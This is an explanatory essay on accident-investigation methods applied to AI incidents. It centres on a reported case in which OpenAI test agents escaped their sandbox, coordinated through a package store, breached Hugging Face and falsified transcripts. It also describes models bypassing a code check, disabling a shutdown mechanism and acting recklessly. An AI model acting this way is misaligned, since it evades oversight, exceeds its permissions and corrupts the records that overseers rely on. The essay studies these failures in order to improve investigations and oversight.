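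Software could take over some of the coding. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025), in *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, trained a small language model to assign HFACS categories to aviation accidents, because manual coding is slow and inconsistent. Such a tool might help a developer with thousands of incident reports, who could rerun it on old reports whenever the categories changed. Like the American pilots, though, it could classify only what an investigator had already written down.

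## Which investigation methods trace failures between teams?

Investigators have to find a failed handover before they can classify it, and that is hard when each witness knows only part of what happened and nobody recorded that a message never arrived. AcciMap, CAST and FRAM are three methods from safety research in which investigators draw a diagram of the organisation or its work and use it to decide whom to question and about what.

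### AcciMap: from the government to the equipment

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed AcciMap in the late 1990s. He argued that serious accidents often follow from ordinary decisions by people in different places, each trying to do a job well and cheaply, who cannot see how their decisions will combine. The investigator therefore puts all those decisions on one page, which she divides into levels. There are usually six:

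1. government policy and budgets;
2. regulators and industry associations;
3. company management and local government;
4. technical and operational management;
5. physical events and the actions of the people directly involved;
6. equipment and surroundings.

The investigator writes the harm near the bottom of the diagram and adds the events that came just before it. For each event, she asks which decision or condition made it possible, writes the answer at the level where it belongs, and draws an arrow from it to the event. She continues upwards until the evidence runs out. A factor with many arrows leading from it is a good candidate for repair.

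In the aspirin case, the summary without the allergy goes on the bottom level and the assistant's answer just above it. The two teams' separate tests go on level 4 and the release procedure on level 3. Arrows from both teams' changes meet at the assistant's answer, so an engineer who started with the summaries would have a reason to look for the dialogue team.

Each arrow in the diagram shows an influence, but a failed handover is often a missing influence. The problem here was that the memory team had no influence on the dialogue team's test. The investigator can add a box labelled "no joint test", but only if she thinks of it herself.

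### CAST: who controls what

CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory, makes missing connections easier to see. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built it on STAMP, her model of how accidents happen. STAMP treats an accident as a failure of control, in which the people and machines in charge did not keep the system within safe limits. This can happen even when every part works as designed. Investigators have traditionally treated an accident as a chain of failures instead. Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* gives the example of water that gets into a tank and corrodes the metal until the tank explodes under pressure.

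A controller is a person, team or program that acts on a process and receives feedback about the result. It bases its decisions on its picture of the process, which engineers call a process model. If the feedback is wrong, late or missing, the picture will be wrong, and a decision that seems sensible to the controller can be dangerous. Managers are also controllers, since they direct their staff and rely on reports from them.

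Walsh, Schulker and Davison (2025), in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, divide the method into five steps:

1. Gather the basic facts: the loss, the hazard that led to it, the safety limit that should have held, and the events.
2. Draw the control structure, with an arrow for each instruction and each piece of feedback.
3. Examine each controller's part in the loss.
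4. Look for flaws in the structure as a whole, such as missing feedback or poor coordination.
5. Recommend improvements.

Investigators do most of their interviewing in step 3. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, they should record each controller's safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions, the circumstances that explain those actions, and the flaws in its mental model (a person's process model).

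Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, applies this to a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that reacted with the catalyst. The pressure rose until the reactor exploded. The safety devices had worked as designed, but one had trapped the gas by closing the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare.

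The operators added heat when the reactor was already too hot and did not respond to alarms. They look responsible in hindsight, but they expected alarms during a restart, and their instruments did not show how fast the temperature was rising. Everyone at the plant also believed that the catalyst could not react with ethylbenzene. Scientists had once shown this, but nobody had repeated the tests after the catalyst's composition changed. The new catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell sites.

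Leveson asks why that experience did not reach Moerdijk. Shell's safety information system may not have contained it, the plant's designers may never have checked, or they may have known about it and thought it did not apply to them. Each explanation would call for a different fix, but the official accident report, which Leveson otherwise thought highly of, did not establish which was correct.

The European Union used the Moerdijk explosion in an exercise to compare investigation methods. According to one team's notes, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2018), the CAST analysis raised many questions that the accident report could not answer but that would have guided the original investigation. CAST is therefore most useful while witnesses are still available.

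### FRAM: when ordinary variation adds up

Erik Hollnagel, one of the researchers who compared investigation manuals, developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, or FRAM. An investigator who uses it begins with how people do the work on a normal day:

1. She lists the functions, meaning the things that people or machines must do. For each she describes the input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing.
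2. She works out how each output normally varies. It may be late, for example, or less precise than usual.
3. She links the functions wherever one depends on another, and looks for places where ordinary variations could reinforce each other.
4. She recommends ways to watch or reduce those variations.

The aspirin case suits FRAM well. Its functions include summarising the conversation, asking about allergies and suggesting a medicine. Summaries vary in how much detail they keep, but this did little harm as long as the assistant repeated its allergy question. After Tuesday's update, the assistant asked only once, early on, so a safe suggestion depended on the summary keeping the answer. With FRAM, the investigator can see this dependence without finding that either team failed at its task, and she could have seen it before the update.

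However, she needs to learn how people actually work, which may differ from the written procedure. She would also have to include "approve the update" as a function, or the diagram would not show who could have delayed it.

### Four controllers at OpenAI

CAST is the natural choice for investigating the Hugging Face breach because the main uncertainties are who knew what, and who could act, in the weeks before it. In this analysis, the loss is the break-in, the hazard is agents with unauthorised internet access, and the safety limit is that agents in a hacking test must not reach outside systems.

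OpenAI has not published a chart of its control structure, so dividing it into an evaluation team, infrastructure operators, security on-call staff and incident leadership is an assumption. Bracketed letters mark the other inferences that the public record neither confirms nor rules out.

The evaluation team started the ExploitGym runs and could presumably stop them (A). To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran the tests without the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking, and let some agents reason for far longer than its customers can. Both choices make sense, since a weak score could hide a dangerous ability. But agents that worked for longer were more likely to probe their surroundings. ExploitGym's creators had claimed that some exercises might be impossible, which the evaluators may have regarded as a flaw in the scores rather than a danger (B). The evaluators also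 lacked feedback on the agents' thinking, because OpenAI had mostly monitored the written reasoning of its employees' coding agents.

The infrastructure operators ran Artifactory, the package store that the agents turned into a message board. OpenAI had introduced it partly as a precaution, so that agents could install software without contacting public sites directly. The agents all had the same login details, which let them post their first notes without exploiting any vulnerability. The operators may not have imagined that agents could use a package store to communicate (C).

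After the July outage, OpenAI withdrew the shared login details from new runs and brought a rebuilt service online. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. OpenAI does not say whether agents or its own engineers made them. Anyone who saw these failures could reasonably have concluded that the repair had worked (D), but on 8 July the agents reached the internet again by a route the repair had not closed.

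On 27 June, the security on-call staff received an alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks machines for open connections. They may have taken the sweep for normal behaviour in a hacking test (E), much as the operators at Moerdijk took alarms to be normal. The on-call staff connected the activity with the message board but advised that the run could continue, perhaps without knowing about the sighting in May or the agents' administrator access (F). They may also have lacked the power to stop it (G). OpenAI now says that staff who are paged may end an experiment, but this doesn't prove that they lacked this power in June.

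The incident leaders presumably approved the restart on 7 July, or could have prevented it (H). OpenAI says the leaders did not know about the message board. If they thought the problem was a software fault that engineers had repaired, resuming the tests made sense. The June finding may have been left out because the July incident report covered only the damaged service (I).

The team that saw an agent on the message board in May might not belong to any of these four groups (J). If so, the diagram needs another box for that team, with no arrow to the leaders. It also needs a box above the leaders for the executives who reportedly put the release schedule ahead of better monitoring. An investigator who interviewed only the people involved in the July outage could have missed both the team and the executives.

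| Inference | Whom to ask | Question |
|---|---|---|
| A. The evaluation team could stop a run | Evaluation team | Who could end a run, and had anyone done so over safety before? |
| B. It saw impossible exercises as a scoring problem | Evaluation team | When did you hear that some exercises might be impossible, and what did you expect agents to do? |
| C. Operators had not imagined agents communicating through Artifactory | Infrastructure operators | Who approved the shared login, and what misuse did they consider? |
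| D. The failed attempts on 6 July looked like proof of a repair | Infrastructure operators | Who made those attempts, who saw them, and what else did you test? |
| E. The port sweep looked like part of the test | On-call staff | What did you think the agents were doing, and what would have made you advise stopping? |
| F. On-call staff lacked earlier information | On-call staff | Which earlier alerts and reports could you see on 27 June? |
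| G. They may have lacked the power to stop the run | On-call staff | Who received your advice, and could you have acted without them? |
| H. Leaders approved the restart or could have stopped it | Incident leadership | Who made the decision, and on what conditions? |
| I. The June finding was missing from the July report | Incident leadership | What did you read before the restart, and who wrote it? |
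| J. The May team was outside the four groups | May team | Whom did you tell, and whom did you believe you should tell? |

If most of these inferences are right, each group saw the same agents differently. The evaluators saw test subjects, the operators saw users of a package store, the on-call staff saw the source of an alert, and the leaders saw the effects of a fault that engineers had repaired. None of these views was foolish, but no one was responsible for comparing them.

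An investigator might recommend that one named person approve every restart after reading all earlier alerts about the same agents, including those from training. OpenAI's planned protocol would clarify who approves a restart, but the published outline doesn't require that person to read earlier alerts.

A weakness of CAST is that an investigator who looks for reasons why an action made sense will nearly always find one. The on-call staff's advice might turn out to be careless once they have answered her questions. The investigator still needs something like the substitution test to tell a reasonable mistake from a careless one.

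### Would another analyst find the same causes?

Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter's *Systems-based accident analysis methods* compared AcciMap and STAMP with HFACS, the aviation classification, by applying all three to the 2008 drowning of six students and their teacher during a guided walk in the Mangatepopo gorge in New Zealand. The methods produced significantly different results. The paper recommended AcciMap for future work, with an added list of failure types specific to the field. The list would make accidents easier to compare, while the map would let investigators include factors at any level.

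A real accident has no verified list of causes to check an analysis against, so the comparison can't establish which analysis was the most accurate. Researchers can more easily test whether two people using the same method agree. In one comparison of four analyses of the same accident, the overlap in causal factors between analysts was 65% for STAMP and 38% for AcciMap. Between analyses made with different methods, the overlap was as low as 8%. STAMP's tighter structure may explain its higher figure, but with only four analyses, differences between the individual analysts may also explain it.

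A later experiment found less difference between the methods. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, by Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, tested AcciMap, CAST and a newer method called AcciNet, and found no meaningful difference in how consistently the same person analysed an accident on separate occasions. Consistent results can still be inaccurate, since an analyst can make the same mistake twice. Their companion study of accuracy, *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, concluded that researchers need to do more work before investigators can use such methods with confidence.

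A systems method also doesn't guarantee that an investigator will look far up the organisation. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019), a review covering AcciMap, HFACS, STAMP and FRAM, found that analysts identified more factors at the lower levels, such as equipment, staff and operating processes. There may really be more causes at those levels, but analysts who work from existing accident reports face the same limit as the American pilots who applied HFACS. The review recommends better incident reporting systems.

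Evidence on the effort required comes mainly from STPA, a related method that engineers use to look for hazards before an accident. Leveson describes a study of a gas-cleaning system at a fertiliser plant. Before the system went into operation, an expert team analysed its design with HAZOP, an established method that considers deviations such as a pipe with no flow. The team recommended 436 actions but missed a flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. After the fire, a second expert team, which knew nothing about it, analysed the same design with STPA. This team found the relevant causes and remedies with less than half as many people and in less than half the time.

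That result is impressive, but it comes from one plant and concerns prevention, which doesn't require reconstructing what a witness knew. Leveson, who invented STPA, accepts that cost comparisons with HAZOP are still needed. She also complains that many published comparisons pit experienced HAZOP teams against people who have barely learned STPA. Her objection is fair, but it also suggests that newcomers find STPA difficult.

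*Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System* describes seven additions to CAST for novices, including templates, reference materials and training. A hospital safety team that received this help analysed an incident and found reasons for the unsafe actions of front-line staff. It also identified and explained unsafe decisions by department managers, and learned more than with its conventional method. This was only one team and one incident, but it suggests that an AI developer could train its own investigators. The developer would probably reserve CAST for incidents that involve several teams, since a simple failure such as an expired password doesn't need a control diagram.

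### From hospitals and refineries to AI

Walsh and colleagues examined 100 cases from the AI Incident Database and identified seven types of loss and 14 hazards, none of them unique to AI. They then used CAST to analyse one case in detail. An American health system used a model to score patients for a programme that offers extra care to people with complex needs. The health system automatically enrolled everyone above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th for evaluation.

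The engineers had trained the model to predict insurance costs as a substitute for medical need. Some groups use less medical care than they need, so their costs are low and the model underestimated how ill they were. As a result, Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score.

The decision to use insurance costs contributed to the failure, but Walsh and colleagues, using CAST, also found that administrators had approved a model whose workings they could not inspect, and that doctors trusted it. Administrators and doctors understood the patients' circumstances better than the engineers did, but their knowledge had not shaped the design. None of the three groups received feedback on how well the model worked after deployment. Walsh and colleagues recommended predicting a better measure of health and including medical experts in the design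 review. They report no interviews with the staff, so explanations such as the doctors' trust are best read as inferences.

AI companies might find such methods slow. For *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners about managing the social and ethical risks of machine learning. They asked for first reactions to STPA and to failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part of a system could fail. The researchers concluded that both methods could give risk assessment a useful structure but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. First reactions can't show how well the methods would work after a year of practice, but they suggest that a developer who wants CAST investigations will have to give people time for them.

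Software might save some of that time. In a four-week project for an AI alignment course, Simon Mylius demonstrated how language models could read incident reports and infer possible causes. He hoped to collect information about causes from many past incidents, and perhaps from imagined future ones, to help companies prioritise their precautions. He cautioned that users must account for the approach's shortcomings.

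The most important limit is the source material. A model working from news reports can't interview the on-call staff. Its training data also includes thousands of accident reports in which communication broke down, so it may suggest that cause here whether or not there is evidence for it. An investigator could still use the output as a list of questions. If the output includes the suggestion that nobody passed on the May sighting, she can ask whether anyone did.

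Mylius has since studied hazard analysis for the most capable AI systems, and in 2025 he applied STPA to a published safety argument for an AI agent that its developer does not fully trust. By examining controllers and their feedback, he identified possible causes of harm that a less structured analysis might miss. He proposed using STPA to supplement tests of what models can do. A developer that had drawn a control structure for STPA before an incident could give it to the investigators, which would save them much of the work in CAST's second step.

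### Asking the model

The agents, not OpenAI's four controllers, broke into Hugging Face, so a full explanation also has to cover why the agents did it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, calls this kind of inquiry model forensics. Researchers run experiments to find out why a model took a harmful action. They call the action misalignment if the model knowingly violated the user's intentions, and a mistake if the model caused harm without realising it.

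The remedy depends on why a model deletes monitoring code. If it is confused, the developer can block destructive commands until a person approves them. If it means to escape oversight, it will look for a way around the block.

Investigators can rarely identify the cause of an action from the action alone. The essay lists ten worrying cases that turned out to have a more benign explanation. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. The behaviour, which looked like self-preservation, stopped when researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the maths.

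Some of the ten explanations are only fairly benign. In one, Claude Mythos Preview took overly aggressive actions because its drive to finish the user's task outweighed the risks. Anthropic later called similar conduct by Mythos 5 reckless and counted it as an alignment failure. So two investigators could agree on why a model acted and still disagree about whether to call it misaligned.

A forensic investigation usually begins with the model's written reasoning, which suggests possible motives. Researchers then change one thing at a time and rerun the model to see whether it behaves as each motive would predict. The essay gives an example involving Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Researchers asked Kimi to set up an automatic check for certain coding errors and then save its work to the project. The project already contained many such errors, so the check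 blocked Kimi's own work. In 13% of runs, Kimi bypassed the check in a way its instructions did not allow. Its reasoning mentioned that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

The researchers first tested whether this was a mistake. If Kimi wanted to avoid the work, it should break the rule less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes say that a third person in the same position ought to leave the errors alone, but it never did.

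The investigators then tested whether Kimi would hide what it had done. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, expecting a deceptive model to choose a narrow review more often after breaking the rule. Kimi did not do this, and they concluded that the laziness was real but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They acknowledged that Kimi might have recognised the test or misunderstood the choice.

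Model forensics also requires at least the full transcript and a copy of the files the agent was working with. Even these may not be enough if the agent used live websites that have since changed. Researchers may not be able to read a future model's reasoning, which would leave them with fewer ideas about what to test. Explaining a model's actions by human motives can also mislead them, because one part of a model may produce an action while another represents it as wrong.

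Much of the published work on the Hugging Face breach examines how the models behaved. METR and Redwood Research produced a 91-page analysis that focuses on how the agents collaborated, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI ran a new test of how readily models compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions. Because OpenAI changed both together, the result doesn't show how much the instructions alone would have helped.

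The result also raises the question of why the evaluation team had used much simpler instructions. Its members may have feared that stricter ones would hide what the models could do, or they may never have considered using them. Investigators can't learn the team's reasons from more experiments on the model, or learn from interviews whether the agents would have obeyed stricter instructions.

The two inquiries also differ in urgency. With a good transcript, researchers can rerun an agent months later from a point before it had any information about the breach. An on-call engineer asked in October what she believed on 27 June has since read the news, which may affect what she remembers.

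## Who should investigate, and what access do they need?

An investigator's mandate sets the questions he may ask and the dates, records and people he may examine, which limits the causes he can find. For example, he can question the on-call engineer about 27 June only if his mandate allows it.

If the company in the aspirin case hires an outside expert to explain the assistant's answer, and gives her the model and the conversation log, she will find that the summary dropped the allergy and that the assistant didn't ask again. To learn that nobody had the job of testing the two changes together, she would also have to talk to both teams and read the release records, and the company may not have agreed to that. An employee could just ask the teams, but he might hesitate to criticise a release procedure his own director had approved.

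### What METR asked for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described what it considers a proper investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents of agents misbehaving and to investigate the worst ones in depth. It wants independent researchers to lead these investigations, or at least review them closely.

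METR's first group of questions concerns the extent and character of the misbehaviour:

- Which models took part, and under what conditions?
- Which safeguards were active?
- How did the agents' reasoning change during the incident?
- Did they deceive people, or collude with each other?
- Would they have done something worse in other circumstances?

Investigators would also try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs that reinforced it and find out whether it emerged suddenly. They would then judge whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably fix the root causes.

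METR wants outside researchers investigating an incident to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. They would also use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar incidents. Ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the resulting model's behaviour changes, would be better still. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower first inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner.

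As The Decoder describes it, the proposal is mostly about models, and a "root cause" is whatever in training or deployment gave the model its motive. Some of the questions touch on the organisation, because people chose the safeguards and planned the remedies. Interviews could also reveal which employees had noticed the misbehaviour and whom they told. But an investigator could answer every question on the list without learning why the May sighting never reached OpenAI's security leaders. That limit is reasonable for investigators whose expertise is in models, as long as someone else investigates the staff's part in the incident.

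### Six days at OpenAI

METR agreed terms with OpenAI the next day, so it could try out part of its proposal almost at once. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out those terms in detail. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice.

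The agreement listed seven questions. Six closely resembled METR's own and covered the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and any concealment or collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the ExploitGym test had contributed to the misbehaviour. This question was useful because impossible exercises turned out to be one reason the agents looked for ways to cheat.

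The agreement excluded three of METR's July topics: whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training and how OpenAI could address it. The third covers most of what METR means by a root cause. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, OpenAI's own investigation process and its planned remedies.

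The investigation formally covered 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The message boards that agents had used in training since May were out of scope. The 27 June alert fell within the investigation's dates, but none of the seven questions covered how OpenAI's staff responded to it.

The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. They could not run the experimental model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented the kind of replays that Anthropic later used to study Mythos 5.

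Wijk and colleagues also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, so METR got the staff interviews it had wanted. But the questions were about the model, covering the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had assembled the data. Asking who had warned whom would have required a different mandate and probably different people.

Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and checking its claims was out of scope. Their work therefore can't confirm OpenAI's statement that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board.

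The investigators had many long transcripts and little time, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. One of the AI analysts overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. For example, when an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent description, the analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues noticed no case of the model lying to them but could not rule it out. They thought that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI.

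### Was limited access better than none?

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, but METR and Redwood had secured the right to describe the main terms of the investigation. The report opens with a statement on whether OpenAI removed anything important. To protect intellectual property, OpenAI limited the verbatim extracts of the models' reasoning to thirty and cut some background on how it had trained and used the experimental model. That background could have helped readers trace the origins of the agents' behaviour.

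Critics found these terms much too restrictive. Some complained that three people were too few for such a large incident, and that the agreement kept the investigators from asking how the misbehaviour arose. Others objected to calling a report independent when the company could redact it and deny the same investigators access next time.

Wijk and colleagues partly concede the last point. They took no payment from OpenAI but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to its models for their analysis. They also knew that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and they acknowledge that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Such pressure is more likely to soften a report's wording than to introduce false claims, but readers cannot tell which passages were softened.

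The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a more specific concern, described in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. Between 13 and 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. Patel doubted that they had set up lasting copies of themselves inside the company, but argued that the public evidence could not rule it out. The investigators could not settle this because the episode fell after their end date, and OpenAI has published little about it.

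Platformer points out that nobody had required OpenAI to publish so much detail. Wijk and colleagues, who investigated from outside the company, found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. The agents had worked out how to generate the test answers within hours of setting up the message board, but they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. This finding corrected the widely held belief, based on press accounts of what OpenAI had disclosed, that the agents were trying to steal the answers. If OpenAI had acted on that explanation, it might have guarded its answers more closely, which would have done little to stop these agents.

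The return visits also improved the report. At first, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit it added a set of nearly 1,200, found by searching for use of the message board. During that visit, the investigators learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a phase in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent, usually one that had given other agents hundreds of assignments. If they had left after the planned two days, they would have misunderstood how the agents organised themselves.

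Limited access clearly helped investigators explain the agents' behaviour, but it helped much less with explaining the staff's decisions. A reader told only that an independent investigation took place could easily assume that it covered both.

Outsiders have since examined one of the excluded subjects, OpenAI's internal monitoring. METR's *Updates* lists an exercise from October in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks trying to defeat it and found several new weaknesses. The findings should help OpenAI improve its monitoring, but they don't explain why the company wasn't monitoring the agents' reasoning during the July test.

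### What Anthropic has been asked

METR is also investigating Anthropic's evaluation incidents, but its list of publications showed no results from that inquiry as of 23 November 2026. On 5 November, METR published a long study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the study is separate from the incident inquiry.

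METR's other work at Anthropic shows how much the terms can vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication, though it did neither. The reviewers expected different terms in future.

The study of AI research went much further. It took 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express, and METR interviewed Anthropic employees. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the accompanying review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material.

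With similar access, METR could ask Anthropic's staff who was supposed to check that the evaluation environment was isolated from the internet. Staff might be less open about this, or about why they dismissed a warning, than about how much faster they work with Claude.

Representative Greg Casar has already put some of these questions to the company. He first wrote to Anthropic on 10 August and received a reply two weeks later. In his follow-up letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released the logs he had requested and had not fully answered most of his questions. Several of them bear directly on failures between teams:

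- Did anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, notice unusual activity before 23 July?
- Did anyone collect the network logs, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them?
- Had anyone inside or outside Anthropic warned that such an incident might happen?
- Which rules determine when staff must tell the company's leaders, the affected parties and the government?

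Casar had already asked about unusual activity in August. OpenAI's admission that a team had seen its agents communicating in May gave him a good reason to ask again. If someone at Irregular had noticed odd traffic and told no one at Anthropic, the misunderstanding between the two companies would have been only part of the failure.

Casar's demand for the logs is reasonable. Anthropic had assured him that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the behaviour, and he replied that nobody outside the company could test this without the records. Publishing raw logs might expose details of the affected organisations, but Anthropic could show them to an investigator in confidence. Casar also asked whether Anthropic would commit to safeguards that guarantee no recurrence, but the answer would not help an investigator because no developer could honestly promise that.

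Casar asked for full answers by 15 September, a commitment to publish METR's findings in full, and the results of Anthropic's follow-up experiments, many of which the company published that month. But a letter from one member of Congress cannot compel a company to answer. Committees can issue subpoenas, but they usually lack the time and technical staff to reconstruct what an agent did.

METR's president, Chris Painter, testified on 30 September before a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, at a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) covers the Hugging Face breach, similar risks across the industry and how to anticipate future incidents. Painter told the senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems do. METR's investigation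 of the breach could supply such facts about the agents, but OpenAI's terms had kept METR from collecting similar facts about the company.

### What lawyers may keep off the page

Even an investigator with full access learns little from the files if nobody wrote down the causes, and companies have legal reasons not to. In the United States, attorney-client privilege generally protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. A related rule protects material prepared for a lawsuit. The underlying facts are not privileged, so a court can still require an engineer to testify about what she saw. But the company may be able to withhold a memo in which an expert working for its lawyers explained why nobody listened to her.

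In the aspirin case, the company's lawyers might hire an expert to review the incident. She concludes that the release procedure was inadequate because nobody tested the two changes together. That conclusion would help the patient's lawyer, so the company's lawyers ask her to give them her conclusions by phone. Her written report covers only the missing allergy and the single question. The report is accurate, but engineers who read it next year won't learn that the two changes were never tested together.

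*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a 2023 article by Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods on how firms may deliberately keep fewer records if they fear someone will use their incident reports in a lawsuit. Wei and Heim add that manufacturers have used confidential settlements and broad court orders to avoid disclosing product defects.

Failures between teams are especially easy to lose this way, because interview notes may be the only record of them, and the lawyers may keep those notes.

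WIRED reported that some of the outside experts who worked on the Hugging Face breach were working for OpenAI's lawyers. These experts may have reached conclusions about the staff's decisions that OpenAI can lawfully keep private. Companies often use this arrangement after a security breach, and it isn't evidence that OpenAI left a cause out of its published report.

Removing legal protection altogether could make people less willing to report incidents. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, the process by which one side in a lawsuit obtains documents from the other. AI engineers might feel the same. Ideally, the law would protect engineers who speak honestly without letting their employers hide the cause of an incident.

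### A transport safety board for AI

Some critics of the OpenAI investigation would prefer something like the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), with a legal right to investigate any sufficiently severe AI incident. The NTSB investigates aircraft accidents and major accidents in other forms of transport in the United States. It can subpoena witnesses and records. It publishes its findings and recommendations, but it cannot fine an airline or change a safety rule. Federal law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

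Wei and Heim consider this lack of regulatory power an advantage. They compared reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Few systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold companies accountable, because the two aims often require opposite designs. People are reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. According to Wei and Heim, companies are more willing to take part in NTSB investigations because the board is not a regulator, is insulated from politics and gives outside parties who join an investigation access to information about the accident.

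Aviation also has a successful voluntary system for reporting hazards. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, gave the job of running it to the space agency NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes names from the reports, and with some exceptions the regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. When the railway regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, only 23 of 800 railway companies took part, and some later left because they thought it ineffective.

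AI developers may behave more like the railways. Wei and Heim note that the developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share information about their models and training data. Voluntary access is also weak because a company that can refuse an inquiry can decide what the inquiry covers, as the OpenAI investigation illustrates.

The table compares the arrangements so far with a body modelled on the NTSB.

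| Investigator | Who decides what to examine | Access to staff | Access to the model | Can the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | The developer | As much as the developer allows | As much as the developer allows | Not applicable |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | OpenAI and the investigators, by agreement | Nine researchers, on the agents and the data | Transcripts, but not the main model | Yes |
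| METR's July proposal | Independent researchers, or the developer with outside review | Interviews | Running the models and searching the training data | Yes, unless a law required it |
| A member of Congress, by letter | The member | Written answers from the company | None | Yes |
| A body modelled on the NTSB | The body, within the law that created it | Interviews, under subpoena if necessary | Depends on that law | No |

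A legal duty doesn't guarantee frank answers either. When the American road safety regulator was unclear about which documents car makers had to hand over, some gave misleading replies or denied that the faults concerned safety. One later recalled cars for the faults it had disputed. Some states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their reporting laws, and companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. A law creating an AI board would therefore have to define precisely which incidents it covers, including whether near misses count.

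Investigators of AI incidents also need different evidence than plane crash investigators do. They may have to rerun a model, so the board would need the power to make a developer preserve it and provide secure access. They also need trustworthy records, but agents can tamper with these. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, and all of these were small tests. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record AI systems' actions as critical to security.

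A drawback of keeping a board's reports out of court is that people harmed by an AI system would have to prove their case with other evidence, though they would still have the published explanation to guide them. The board could also establish who made each important decision, as Thompson recommends, without publishing the person's name.

Wei and Heim's evidence for an AI board is indirect because they studied how organisations report incidents more than how they investigate them. They also did not weigh the costs of a new system against its benefits. An AI board could focus too much on the models, especially if it recruited mostly machine learning researchers. Congress could guard against this by requiring every investigation to establish which teams had relevant information before the incident, whom they told and who had the authority to act.
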